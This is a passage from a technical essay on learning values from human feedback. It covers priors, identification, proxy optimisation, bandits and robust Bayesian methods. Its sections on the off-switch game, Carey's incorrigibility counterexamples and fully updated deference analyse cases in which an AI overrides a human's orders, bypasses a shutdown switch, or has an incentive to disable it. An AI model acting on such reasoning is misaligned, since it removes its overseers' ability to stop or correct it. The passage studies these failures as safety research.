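Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a comparable pattern one stage later, in language models they had fine-tuned on preferences (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*). In their test, someone has baked a cake and asks a speaker for an opinion. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars, and the language model must choose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

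To interpret the choices, they used a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to human answers. It assumes that the probability of saying u is proportional to

exp(α × [ω_inf·U_inf(u) + ω_soc·U_soc(u) + ω_pre·U_pre(u)])

The three U terms measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to show. The ω's are the weights on these aims, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. This is the same problem the errand assistant faced, but with three value dimensions. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights using Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior.

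They tested every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two sets of feedback and two training methods. As expected, UltraFeedback, which its creators designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on being informative, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which emphasise harmlessness, raised the weight on kindness. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. But whichever feedback and training method were used, the Qwen models kept a higher weight on informativeness and a lower weight on self-presentation than the Llama models.

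The one exception was the balance that the speaker wants to project. All four combinations that used PPO, which relies on a separate reward model, ended near 0.7 on a scale where 1 means fully informative. Under DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons, the Qwen models ended near 1 and the Llama models ended lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which may be why they converged.

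The experiment shows that the choice of base model can matter more than the choice of feedback. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces cognitive biases in language models mainly to pretraining, and attributes only a little variation to randomness in training. The experiment is weak evidence about whether the feedback identifies the weights, because each model went through the preference data only once at this stage and both methods include the penalty for moving away from the base model. With that penalty, two base models should end up with different behaviour even after unlimited training on a perfect reward.

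### Equal test scores, different preferences

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score doesn't control for any of this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared benchmark scores with social preferences across 24 models. Higher scores went with better accuracy on tests of safety and ethics (rank correlation 0.80) and, less strongly, with avoiding racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes. The correlation was −0.37 for gender stereotypes and −0.09, close to none, for the size of a model's gender bias. The models differ in training data as well as pretraining, so these results don't show which is responsible.

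Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that a measured preference can depend a lot on the form of the question. On one set of everyday moral judgments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model ranked the right answer higher in 39% of pairs, and in 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. This is also a reason for caution about the agency and communion results. Christian and colleagues varied their wording, but every prompt asked for the best or worst thing in one word, and few real answers are that short.

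*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the original test, describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for good results in fine-tuning. It advises developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model in their own set-up instead of using the published model. *One Bias After Another* cites evidence that fine-tuning works better when the reward model and the language model share a base. This may be sound advice for performance, but it means the same pretraining enters the fine-tuning formula twice, through π₀ and through r, so neither provides an independent check on a leaning in the base model.

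### Telling uninformative feedback from slow learning

One can test whether feedback is uninformative or learning is merely slow by keeping the models and the training method fixed and changing what the comparisons contain. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and recorded how often the answers on each topic were supportive, opposed or neutral.

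Training on example conversations, the stage before preference training, changed these proportions quickly. In one Llama model, the neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of that stage. Preference training on UltraFeedback then usually changed them much less. Support on abortion, for example, rose by 5 to 11 points depending on the method, though support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data took nearly the same positions. When they built artificial pairs that differed in position, the same training methods did reshape the models' values.

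This is the closest match to the errand assistant whose pairs all offer equal privacy. The methods could change the values in question, but the ordinary comparisons contained almost no information about them. Because the answers were nearly but not exactly matched, this is strictly a case of weak identification.

A small amount of feedback can change a reward model when it bears on a value. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that 1,000 pairs favouring harmful answers were enough to make reward models favour harm on open-ended general questions outside the training data. Language models given the same pairs changed much less. Christian and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many pairs to close the Llama–Gemma gap with general-purpose preferences.

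More data cannot resolve some differences between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt doesn't change the probability of any comparison, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. The constant doesn't affect the choice among answers to a single prompt, but it matters when one combines several reward models by taking their median or lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term that pulls the scores for each pair towards zero, which in effect acts as a prior on the constant.

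More generally, the comparisons fix the relative value of two answers only if a chain of comparisons, or a feature the answers share, connects them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines such connections by comparing four reward models on the same test. Each model used the same frozen Llama network and was trained on 10,000 pairs from a different data set. How well the training comparisons connected to the test answers helped explain the differences in accuracy, even after accounting for the size of the learned reward differences. Since the base model and the number of pairs were the same, the differences in accuracy came from what the comparisons covered.

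No one has yet applied this kind of test to the Qwen gap. If training on a few thousand pairs that set agency against communion closed the gap, that would suggest the general-purpose preferences contained too little information about this choice. If the gap remained, the limits of the training method would be the more likely explanation.

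## Tracing the prior's effect on decisions, optimisation and deference

Suppose the errand assistant has learned that w₁ = 1, but the two options in every pair it showed the person were equally private, so its average for w₂ is still the one its designer chose. It then finds a service that is 0.1 units faster than the usual one and 1,000 units less private. If the prior average for w₂ is 0, the assistant calculates an expected gain of 0.1 and accepts. If the prior average is 0.001, a difference the designer would hardly notice, it calculates 0.1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = −0.9 and refuses.

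The assistant's uncertainty about w₂ does not affect this choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward. Suppose the prior for w₂ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The service then has almost a 50% chance of harming the person, by about 800 on average if it does. The assistant still accepts, because the benefit in the other half of the curve is equally large. An assistant that guarded against the worst values compatible with the feedback would refuse.

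### When the prior changes no decision

Most choices are less lopsided. With w₁ = 1, an assistant accepts an option that gains g units of speed and loses L units of privacy if the assistant's average for w₂ is below g/L. Two assistants therefore disagree about such an option only if g/L lies between their averages.

The two teams with prior averages of 0.5 and 3 each collected 10,000 ratings of nearly matched pairs. If the true weight is 1 and the prior still counts for 50% of each estimate, their estimates are about 0.75 and 2. Both teams accept an option that gains three units of speed for each unit of privacy lost and refuse one that gains half a unit. They disagree only about options that gain between 0.75 and 2 units. The prior for w₂ also makes no difference when all the available options are equally private or, if both averages are positive, when one option is better on both dimensions.

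Whether the prior matters thus depends on which options the assistant considers, and a more capable assistant usually considers more of them.

### Why a wider search makes the prior matter more

An assistant that maximises expected value picks the option with the highest estimate. If it undervalues privacy, it most overestimates the options that give up the most privacy, and a wider search turns up more extreme options of this kind.

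Suppose that finishing an errand x units sooner loses the person x² units of privacy, because the assistant has to send her details to more and more firms. Her true weights on speed and privacy are both 1, so the result is worth x − x² to her. An assistant whose average for the privacy weight, w₂, is m maximises x − m·x² instead. The table compares a narrow search, over values of x up to 0.5, with a wide one, over values up to 10.

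| Average for w₂ | Narrow search: x chosen | True value | Wide search: x chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | −20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | −90 |

With the narrow search, all four priors lead to the best possible choice, so a trial at this stage would reveal no problems with any of them. Their results differ greatly once the search widens.

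In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. If the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

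That outcome need not be bad, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which it must be bad. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, completely optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute brings the person down to any given level of utility or below, however low that level is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails if the condition does. One way to satisfy the condition is for each attribute to bring diminishing returns relative to its cost.

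Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Say the first two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement might first move all four to 5, which raises utility to 20, the highest possible. It then continues until the first two reach about 7.1 and the others fall to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. The early improvement could easily persuade a developer that revenue and engagement were a sound proxy for utility.

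A prior average of exactly 0 for an unidentified weight has the same effect as omitting the attribute, so the theorem applies. The theorem doesn't apply to an average of 0.1, which in the table makes the assistant stop at 5 instead of 10. It also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises it completely. If the robot can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly at those fixed levels, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But someone would have to know which attributes to hold constant.

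Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can switch the robot off or change its proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot may gain a tiny amount of an attribute mentioned in the proxy while destroying an enormous amount of an unmentioned one. The person then does best to switch it off immediately. If the robot gives up unmentioned attributes only where this increases the mentioned ones, she can keep improving her situation for a while by making sure the proxy includes the attributes she currently cares about most and updating it before the world has changed much.

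A small error in the learned reward function can matter even when no attribute is missing. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the true goal gives a large reward, but reaching it means spending a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward function gives even a small reward to a step on the way, the policy with the highest average reward keeps the system at that step forever.

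### What a question is worth

Before accepting the service, the assistant could ask the person a question. The value of a question is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for w₂, an answer that revealed w₂ exactly would be worth about 399, because the assistant could then refuse whenever the service was harmful. Asking the person to rate a pair matched on privacy is worth nothing, because the assistant would make the same choice whatever the answer. If it can ask only questions like this, the assistant gains nothing by asking and acts on its prior.

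Weak feedback has a very different effect here from no feedback. A single rating of a pair that differs by 0.01 in privacy shifts the average for w₂ by only about 0.01 in either direction. But at stakes of 1,000, that shift makes the rating worth about 3.9, or 39 times the gain in speed. An assistant that calculates the value of information would therefore keep asking for such ratings before a choice this large, even though it needs 10,000 of them to halve the prior's share.

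A confident prior removes this incentive. If the standard deviation is 0.0001 instead of 1, the assistant expects to gain only 0.008 from an exact answer, even though that answer would settle the matter. It therefore won't ask if the time and annoyance of a question would make the person worse off by 0.01.

### Learners that stop asking too soon

Economists call the result *incomplete learning*, and they have studied it mostly in *bandit problems*, where a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns about an arm only by trying it. As *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) illustrates, beliefs about an arm stop changing once the decision-maker abandons it. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) showed that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never discover the true demand, even when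 following the best possible policy.

Suppose the assistant can book through a familiar site or a new, more private one. The new site is either better for the person by 1 per errand or worse by 1, and one trial would reveal which. Future errands are discounted by γ = 0.9. If the probability that the new site is better is p, a trial loses 1 − 2p on average now and brings 9p in expected later gains, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. An assistant with a prior of 10% tries the new site and learns whether it is better. One with a prior of 5% never tries it and, if the new site is better, loses 1 on every errand without finding out. Its choice is still optimal given its prior. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1%, but an assistant with a prior below that still never tries the new site.

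Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, put a limit on how much an optimal learner will sacrifice for information. At each step they measure how much expected immediate reward the learner gives up. The expected total over all time is at most

(expected highest reward − expected lowest reward) × γ / (1 − γ)

whatever the prior. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9. If a learner tried two arms of different quality forever, it would learn which was worse and still keep paying to try it, so the total would be infinite. An optimal learner therefore tries all arms but one only finitely often, and the arm that it keeps is not always the best one. Brezzi and Lai (2000) had already proved this for independent arms, in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. The result depends on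 discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a proof that, without it, the corresponding rule learns completely.

A learner can also stop learning while it is still uncertain. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a seller who knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and who always sets the price with the highest expected profit on the next customer. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance, so a sale or a refusal gives no evidence about which formula is correct. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two thirds will choose this price and keep choosing it.

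Other sellers can drift towards that belief but never cross it. If the second formula is true, a seller who starts by giving it 50% never learns this, while one who starts at 80% has an even chance of learning it. Data from any other price could easily separate the two formulas. Harrison and colleagues found that a seller who tries a different price whenever the belief comes close to two thirds loses very little. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the best version of this strategy lost about as much as the expected profit from four customers.

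Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show more generally that beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), they prove that an agent can learn every identified parameter by following a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. A designer can therefore ensure complete learning of an identified weight with only a small loss in performance. This doesn't help with w₂ if all the pairs are matched.

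### The off-switch game

The person might also stop the assistant before it does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game between a robot and a human to ask when a system would let her stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

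If the human always allows actions that are good for her and stops those that are bad, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to any free and informative answer. For the service that gains 0.1 and loses 1,000, with a prior standard deviation of 1 for w₂, acting at once is worth 0.1 to the assistant and waiting is worth about 399.

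People make mistakes, so waiting has a cost. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U, and a correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions match her interests. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

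If the assistant is certain that w₂ = 0, then σ = 0 and waiting for her can only lower the expected value. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that she will press the switch by accident, waiting is worth 0.099 and acting is worth 0.1, so it bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it is right to bypass the passenger. The assistant would make the same calculation if it were certain only because its designer forgot about privacy.

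Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Additional uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less valuable to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Carey's counterexamples

The robot in this game works out the benefit of waiting from its own beliefs. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when those beliefs are wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.)

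In Carey's first game, one action is worth 1. Another is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the system assigns the second action a value of 54 when θ = 1. A faulty system then takes the second action whatever the human says, because it rates that action higher under both values of θ. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions she gives. Adding a shutdown button doesn't change this, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it.

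Hard-coding obedience to the button helps. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives her 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty. But the losses return if the system can avoid the situations in which the button can be used. A large reward for shutting down makes every system shut down, including those that work. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned is effective only if avoiding the button reduces the system's reward, even slightly.

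These games use an error in the reward function, and Carey says that a mistaken prior produces the same failures "with trivial modification". For example, suppose there is no sign error, but the designer gave θ = 1 a prior probability of one in 100,000. The system assumes that the human orders the best action 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random. Her order to take the safe action multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 0.995/0.005 = 199, which raises its probability to about 0.2%. The system still values the risky action at 1.9, so it overrides her. No value of θ has a prior probability of zero, so enough independent orders would change its decision, but one mistake loses 50.

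Carey gives a counterexample to the proposal that a system should act on its own only after it has predicted the human's choices accurately for a while. The system in his example can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. It predicts the human's choices perfectly but picks the worse action every time. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with a value learner that has no incentive to remove or work around the module, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

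### Deference after the learning is over

Another objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even when the system starts with suitable uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. An uncertain system defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it might do better still to find out what she knows and then act without her.

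Suppose the system considers three sets of values equally likely, and for each set it has a plan worth 10 under those values and 0 under the other two. Acting now has an expected value of 10/3, or about 3.3. Letting people switch it off and carry on by themselves has an expected value of 6, so it accepts the shutdown. But if it could avoid the shutdown, study people for a while and then pick the right plan, the expected value might be 9 after subtracting the value lost to the delay, so its uncertainty would give it a reason to resist. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the switch is the only source of information. They acknowledge that with other sources, a robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

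This would do no harm if the system learned the person's real values. But if all three sets omit privacy, the system ends up confident in one of them and treats her objections as mistakes. Making the values impossible to learn from her behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because her decision to press the switch would then provide no information about them either. If uncertainty remains after all the learning, the system acts on an average over the remaining possibilities, as in the choice between 0.1 and 1,000.

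### When an intervention is evidence

A defender of the approach can reply that the intervention supplies the evidence about w₂ that matched ratings never give, because the person is deciding about the actual service. Suppose the assistant has the bell-curve prior with standard deviation 1, proposes the service and sees her press the switch. If it assumes that she presses exactly when the service is bad for her, it learns that w₂ is above 0.0001, and the average value it expects for w₂ rises from 0 to 0.8.

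This works only if the feedback model makes her decision depend on w₂. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the model treats presses as random, waiting has no advantage over the better of acting and shutting down. The prior must also assign enough probability to harmful values for a press to outweigh the chance of an accident.

She must also be able to see the harm. If the service sells her details without telling her, she lets it go ahead. An assistant that assumes she knew will take this as evidence that w₂ is below 0.0001, and its average estimate of w₂ will fall from 0 to −0.8. It will then look for services that give away more of her data.

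Even when she is well informed, her press may have several explanations. She may care about privacy, or she may just dislike dealing with an unfamiliar firm. If either would make her press, observing the press doesn't change the prior odds between them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for an assistant with two candidate goals. When the human's action is optimal under both, the assistant remains uncertain which goal is the true one, even if the human never makes mistakes.

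When these conditions hold and her decisions are the only source of information about w₂, the assistant has a reason to keep the switch working until it has learned w₂. After that, its willingness to defer on the remaining choices depends on whether its prior still allows for something else she might care about.

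## Testing the prior's influence and reducing it

A developer can test for the prior's influence before a system makes any decision that depends on the prior. The first checks need only computing time, while later ones need new answers from people. Where nobody can give an answer, the developer has to choose how the system should act without one.

### Refitting with other priors

The first check is to fit the same feedback with several priors a competent team might have chosen and compare what the resulting systems would do. Learners A, B and C were given only ratings of pairs with Δx = (1, 1). After 100 ratings that average 3, they value three new options as follows.

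| Option's advantage in speed and privacy | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | All accept |
| (3, −1) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | All accept |
| (1, −1) | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | A accepts, B and C refuse |

The disagreement in the last row proves that the prior decides that case. Agreement proves less, because a prior that wasn't tested could still lead to a different choice. For example, a fourth team with prior averages of (0, 2) and the same variances as A's would end near (0.5, 2.5) and refuse the second option, which it would score at 3 × 0.5 − 2.5 = −1. The test should therefore use priors that differ where the feedback is least informative, in their variances and correlations as well as their averages. It should also include the extreme options that a wide search would find.

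Comparing decisions is necessary because ratings that the developer holds back at random also come from matched pairs, and A and B predict the same rating for each pair. Held-back ratings help little more when the pairs are nearly matched. The two teams that still disagreed about privacy after 10,000 ratings of nearly matched pairs make predictions that differ by only 0.0125 for pairs like those in the data. Detecting that difference in the average rating, at two standard errors, takes 25,600 held-back ratings.

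Test pairs drawn from the choices the system will face are much more useful. If the true weights are (2, 1), ratings of the third option average 1, so B's mean squared error is 5 and A's is 1. Once the developer has such ratings, the system should learn from them too.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, distinguish this kind of global check, which uses a whole set of priors, from a local one, which measures how far the posterior moves when the prior changes slightly. In the bell-curve examples, the local check gives the prior's weight directly. Raising the prior average of w₁ − w₂ by 0.1 raises A's posterior average of that difference by 0.1, while the same change for w₁ + w₂ raises the posterior average of the sum by only 0.0005. Giacomini and colleagues recommend judging how strongly data identify a quantity by this sensitivity rather than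 by how much the posterior differs from the prior.

A neural reward model has no formula for its prior, so the nearest equivalent to varying the prior is to train several base models on the same comparisons, with repeated runs for each. This test shows whether the choice of base model affects which answers the reward models rank highest. It can't show that a learned value is right if all the base models share the same bias.

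### Reporting what came from the feedback

Refitting finds some of the decisions that depend on the prior. To show a reader why they depend on it, the developer can follow Moon and Schorfheide and publish the identified set and the conditional prior beside the posterior. For learner A, the report could be as short as this:

| Quantity | 90% interval from the ratings alone | Contribution of the prior | 90% interval from the posterior |
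|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | 2.84 to 3.16 | Almost none | 2.83 to 3.15 |
| w₁ − w₂ | None; every value fits | Average 1, standard deviation 1.4, whatever the sum | −1.3 to 3.3 |

Someone who saw only the last column might think that the ratings had made a difference of 10 unlikely.

The designer can easily simulate the conditional prior by drawing many pairs of weights from the prior, keeping those whose sum is close to 3, and plotting their differences. For learner C the plot would centre on −0.8, which might surprise a designer who had chosen a prior average of +1.

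Finding the identified set is harder, because the exact check described earlier works for weighted sums but not for neural networks. A developer could instead search for a second reward model that fits the comparisons about as well as the first but scores some important option as differently as possible. If the search succeeds, the comparisons don't settle that option's value. A failed search doesn't show that they do, because the search may have been too weak.

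The identified set also depends on the designer's assumptions, and it looks too narrow if the designer left out a feature or misjudged how people rate. Some of these assumptions can be tested. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) propose calculating the posterior probability that any values fit both the feedback and the assumptions. Suppose the designer assumes that neither weight is negative, but 100 ratings of matched pairs average −0.05. With a nearly flat prior for the sum, the probability that the sum is positive, as the assumption requires, is only 31%. The conditional prior doesn't affect this figure. But a high probability wouldn't confirm the assumption, because weights of 4 and −1 also have a positive sum.

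### Replacing one prior by many

Publishing a conditional prior leaves it just as arbitrary. Giacomini and Kitagawa's main proposal is to avoid choosing one. They keep a single prior for φ, the part of a person's values that determines the feedback, and combine it with every conditional prior that stays within the identified set. Updating each resulting prior by Bayes' rule gives a set of posteriors.

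For a single number, such as the value of an option, this set is easy to summarise. Let ℓ(φ) and u(φ) be the lowest and highest values that the number takes in the identified set. The posterior averages then fill the interval

from E[ℓ(φ) | D] to E[u(φ) | D]

where D is the feedback and E is the average over the posterior for φ. A conditional prior that puts all its probability on the lowest value in each identified set produces the lower end, and one that always picks the highest produces the upper end.

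Suppose again that neither weight is negative, and that the assistant has learned from the ratings that their sum is 3, give or take 0.1. The option (2, 1) is worth between 3 and 6 under every conditional prior, so the assistant can accept it. A, B and C all accepted the option (3, −1), but it is worth between −3 and 9, so its value is negative under some conditional priors. The option (1, −1) is worth between −3 and 3. As ratings of matched pairs accumulate, these ranges approach the true identified sets and stop shrinking.

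Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much apparent precision a single prior adds. They compare the usual 90% interval with the shortest interval that has at least 90% probability under every posterior in the set. For (1, −1), the interval for the whole set is about 6.26 wide. If a designer had used a conditional prior with average 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the usual interval would be about 1.64 wide. The measure is 1 − 1.64/6.26, or 74%, which means that choosing this single prior makes the interval 74% narrower, a reduction that a reader might credit to the data.

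This method can miss weak identification because it uses a single prior for φ, which includes everything that unlimited feedback would settle. If the pairs are nearly but not exactly matched, the range for w₁ − w₂ shrinks to one number, even though most of that number may still come from the prior. For such values the developer needs the refitting test, with priors that differ over φ as well.

#### Choosing the set

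If the designer allows every conditional prior, the resulting range of −3 to 3 doesn't settle whether to accept the option, and the designer may know more than that. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, object that the full set discards evidence from earlier studies. The full set also treats a prior that is certain of the most extreme value the same as one that spreads its probability over the whole identified set.

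The designer can narrow the set by starting from a benchmark prior and stating how much to doubt it. Suppose the benchmark gives (1, −1) an average value of 1, and the designer trusts it at 90%. Each conditional prior in the set then mixes 90% of the benchmark with 10% of an arbitrary distribution. The lowest average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 and the highest is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the assistant accepts. Statisticians call this an *ε-contaminated* set, and here ε is 10%. The 2021 review describes another option, which is to fix the prior for each weight separately and leave open how the weights depend on each other. This suits designers who have opinions about speed and about privacy but not about how the two are related.

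*Estimation Under Ambiguity* instead allows all conditional priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence λ of the benchmark. If the benchmark is a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, its average can move by up to 0.5 × √(2λ) in either direction. Because λ is hard to interpret by itself, the paper suggests choosing it to match what people already know. For example, if studies of similar customers put the average value of (1, −1) somewhere between 0 and 2, then λ should be 2. However, the divergence is infinite for any prior that gives probability to something the benchmark excludes, so values that the benchmark rules out stay ruled out however large λ is.

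The designer might also want to vary the prior for φ, but the same paper keeps it fixed so that every prior in the set fits the feedback equally well. Otherwise, the range could be wide only because some priors predicted ratings that were never given, and not because of anything the feedback leaves undetermined.

A wide range can still be the correct answer. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's application, which estimates how a country's output responds to monetary policy, every 90% interval they report for the full set contains zero. They conclude that when economists assume only the direction of certain effects, the standard results depend largely on the choice of prior. They suggest reporting both the single-prior and multiple-prior results, and take no position on which approach is the right way to represent belief.

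### Asking questions that separate the candidates

The range for (1, −1) is wide because every pair so far was matched. The remedy is to have the person rate a pair with Δx = (1, −1). Each such rating is w₁ − w₂ plus noise. The prior variance of this difference is 2, so after n ratings the prior weight is

1 / (1 + 2n)

One rating lowers the prior's weight to a third, and ten lower it to 1/21, about 5%. Learners A and B started 2 apart on the value of this option, and after ten ratings they are about 0.1 apart. If the ten ratings average 1, A estimates 1.0 and B estimates 0.9, and both accept. Lowering the prior's weight to 1% takes 50 ratings, compared with 495,000 of the nearly matched kind.

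These answers can't narrow a set that contains every conditional prior. One prior in the set gives probability 1 to the whole weight belonging to privacy, and Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 1. After the ten new ratings, the range of averages would still run from about −2.6 to 2.8. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, argues that such complete ignorance makes sense only if no conceivable data could distinguish between the priors in the set. Once the separating question is available, w₁ − w₂ becomes part of φ, and the designer has to give it an ordinary prior that the answers can revise.

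#### Letting the system choose

In *active reward learning*, the system picks its own questions, usually the ones that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. For bell curves, the expected information from one rating is

½ ln(1 + variance of the predicted rating / variance of the noise)

where the first variance comes only from uncertainty about the weights. After 100 matched ratings, learner A expects 0.005 nats from another matched pair and 0.55 nats from a pair with Δx = (1, −1). It would therefore choose the right question by itself, since the second figure is about 110 times the first.

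A confident prior removes this incentive too. If A's prior variance for w₁ − w₂ were 0.0001, the separating question's expected information gain would be 0.00005 nats, and A would keep asking about matched pairs. To avoid this, the developer can choose some questions without using the prior, by finding the combination of features that has varied least in the pairs so far and asking about options that differ in it. Asking about the options on which the refitted systems disagree most has a similar effect.

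The criterion for choosing questions also has to measure uncertainty about the person's values rather than about their answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the hardest comparison to predict is between two identical options, but the person's choice between them gives no information about their values. No criterion will select a question about a feature that the designer left out.

#### Questions without safe or reliable answers

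Some ways of learning what the person values would harm her. For example, the assistant would have to leak her medical records to observe how much she minds a leak. It can ask her to imagine the leak instead, but people may misjudge how they would feel, and repeating the question doesn't remove an error that all the answers share.

Suppose hypothetical ratings of (1, −1) are all off by the same unknown amount, with mean 0 and variance τ². The prior weight after n ratings becomes

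(τ² + 1/n) / (2 + τ² + 1/n)

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 (τ² = 0.25), the prior still has a weight of 15% after ten ratings, and more ratings can't bring it below 11%. The 0.5 is itself an assumption about how people answer.

Other answers are unreliable because the person has no settled view. She may never have thought about a new kind of service, and her answer may change with the assistant's wording. If she overlooks part of the privacy difference between two options, her answer to the separating question depends on her attention as well as her values. The service may also copy the contacts in her phone, and she can't speak for the people listed there.

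### Acting when no question helps

The assistant must then accept or refuse the option while w₁ − w₂ is still unsettled. If it acts on the prior's average, the designer's choice of prior determines the decision, so the assistant accepts under A and refuses under B.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule that needs no prior over the reward functions that fit the feedback. They note that most existing algorithms pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Their rule finds the largest loss each possible output could cause under any of these functions, and chooses the output for which this loss is smallest.

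In their simulated example, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and must use six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons) to estimate how much more Alice would value one way of driving down a road of such objects than another. The true answer is 0.39, and the reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The rule picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the same set could be wrong by 1.64.

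The maximum error of 0.82 is perhaps more useful than the estimate. It measures how harmful an ambiguity could be, whereas Skalse and colleagues' framework only classifies the ambiguity as harmless or harmful for a given use. Here the maximum error is large enough that the learner can't determine which way of driving Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution, because even the best output can lead to an unacceptable loss. Their algorithm also covers only a limited family of tasks.

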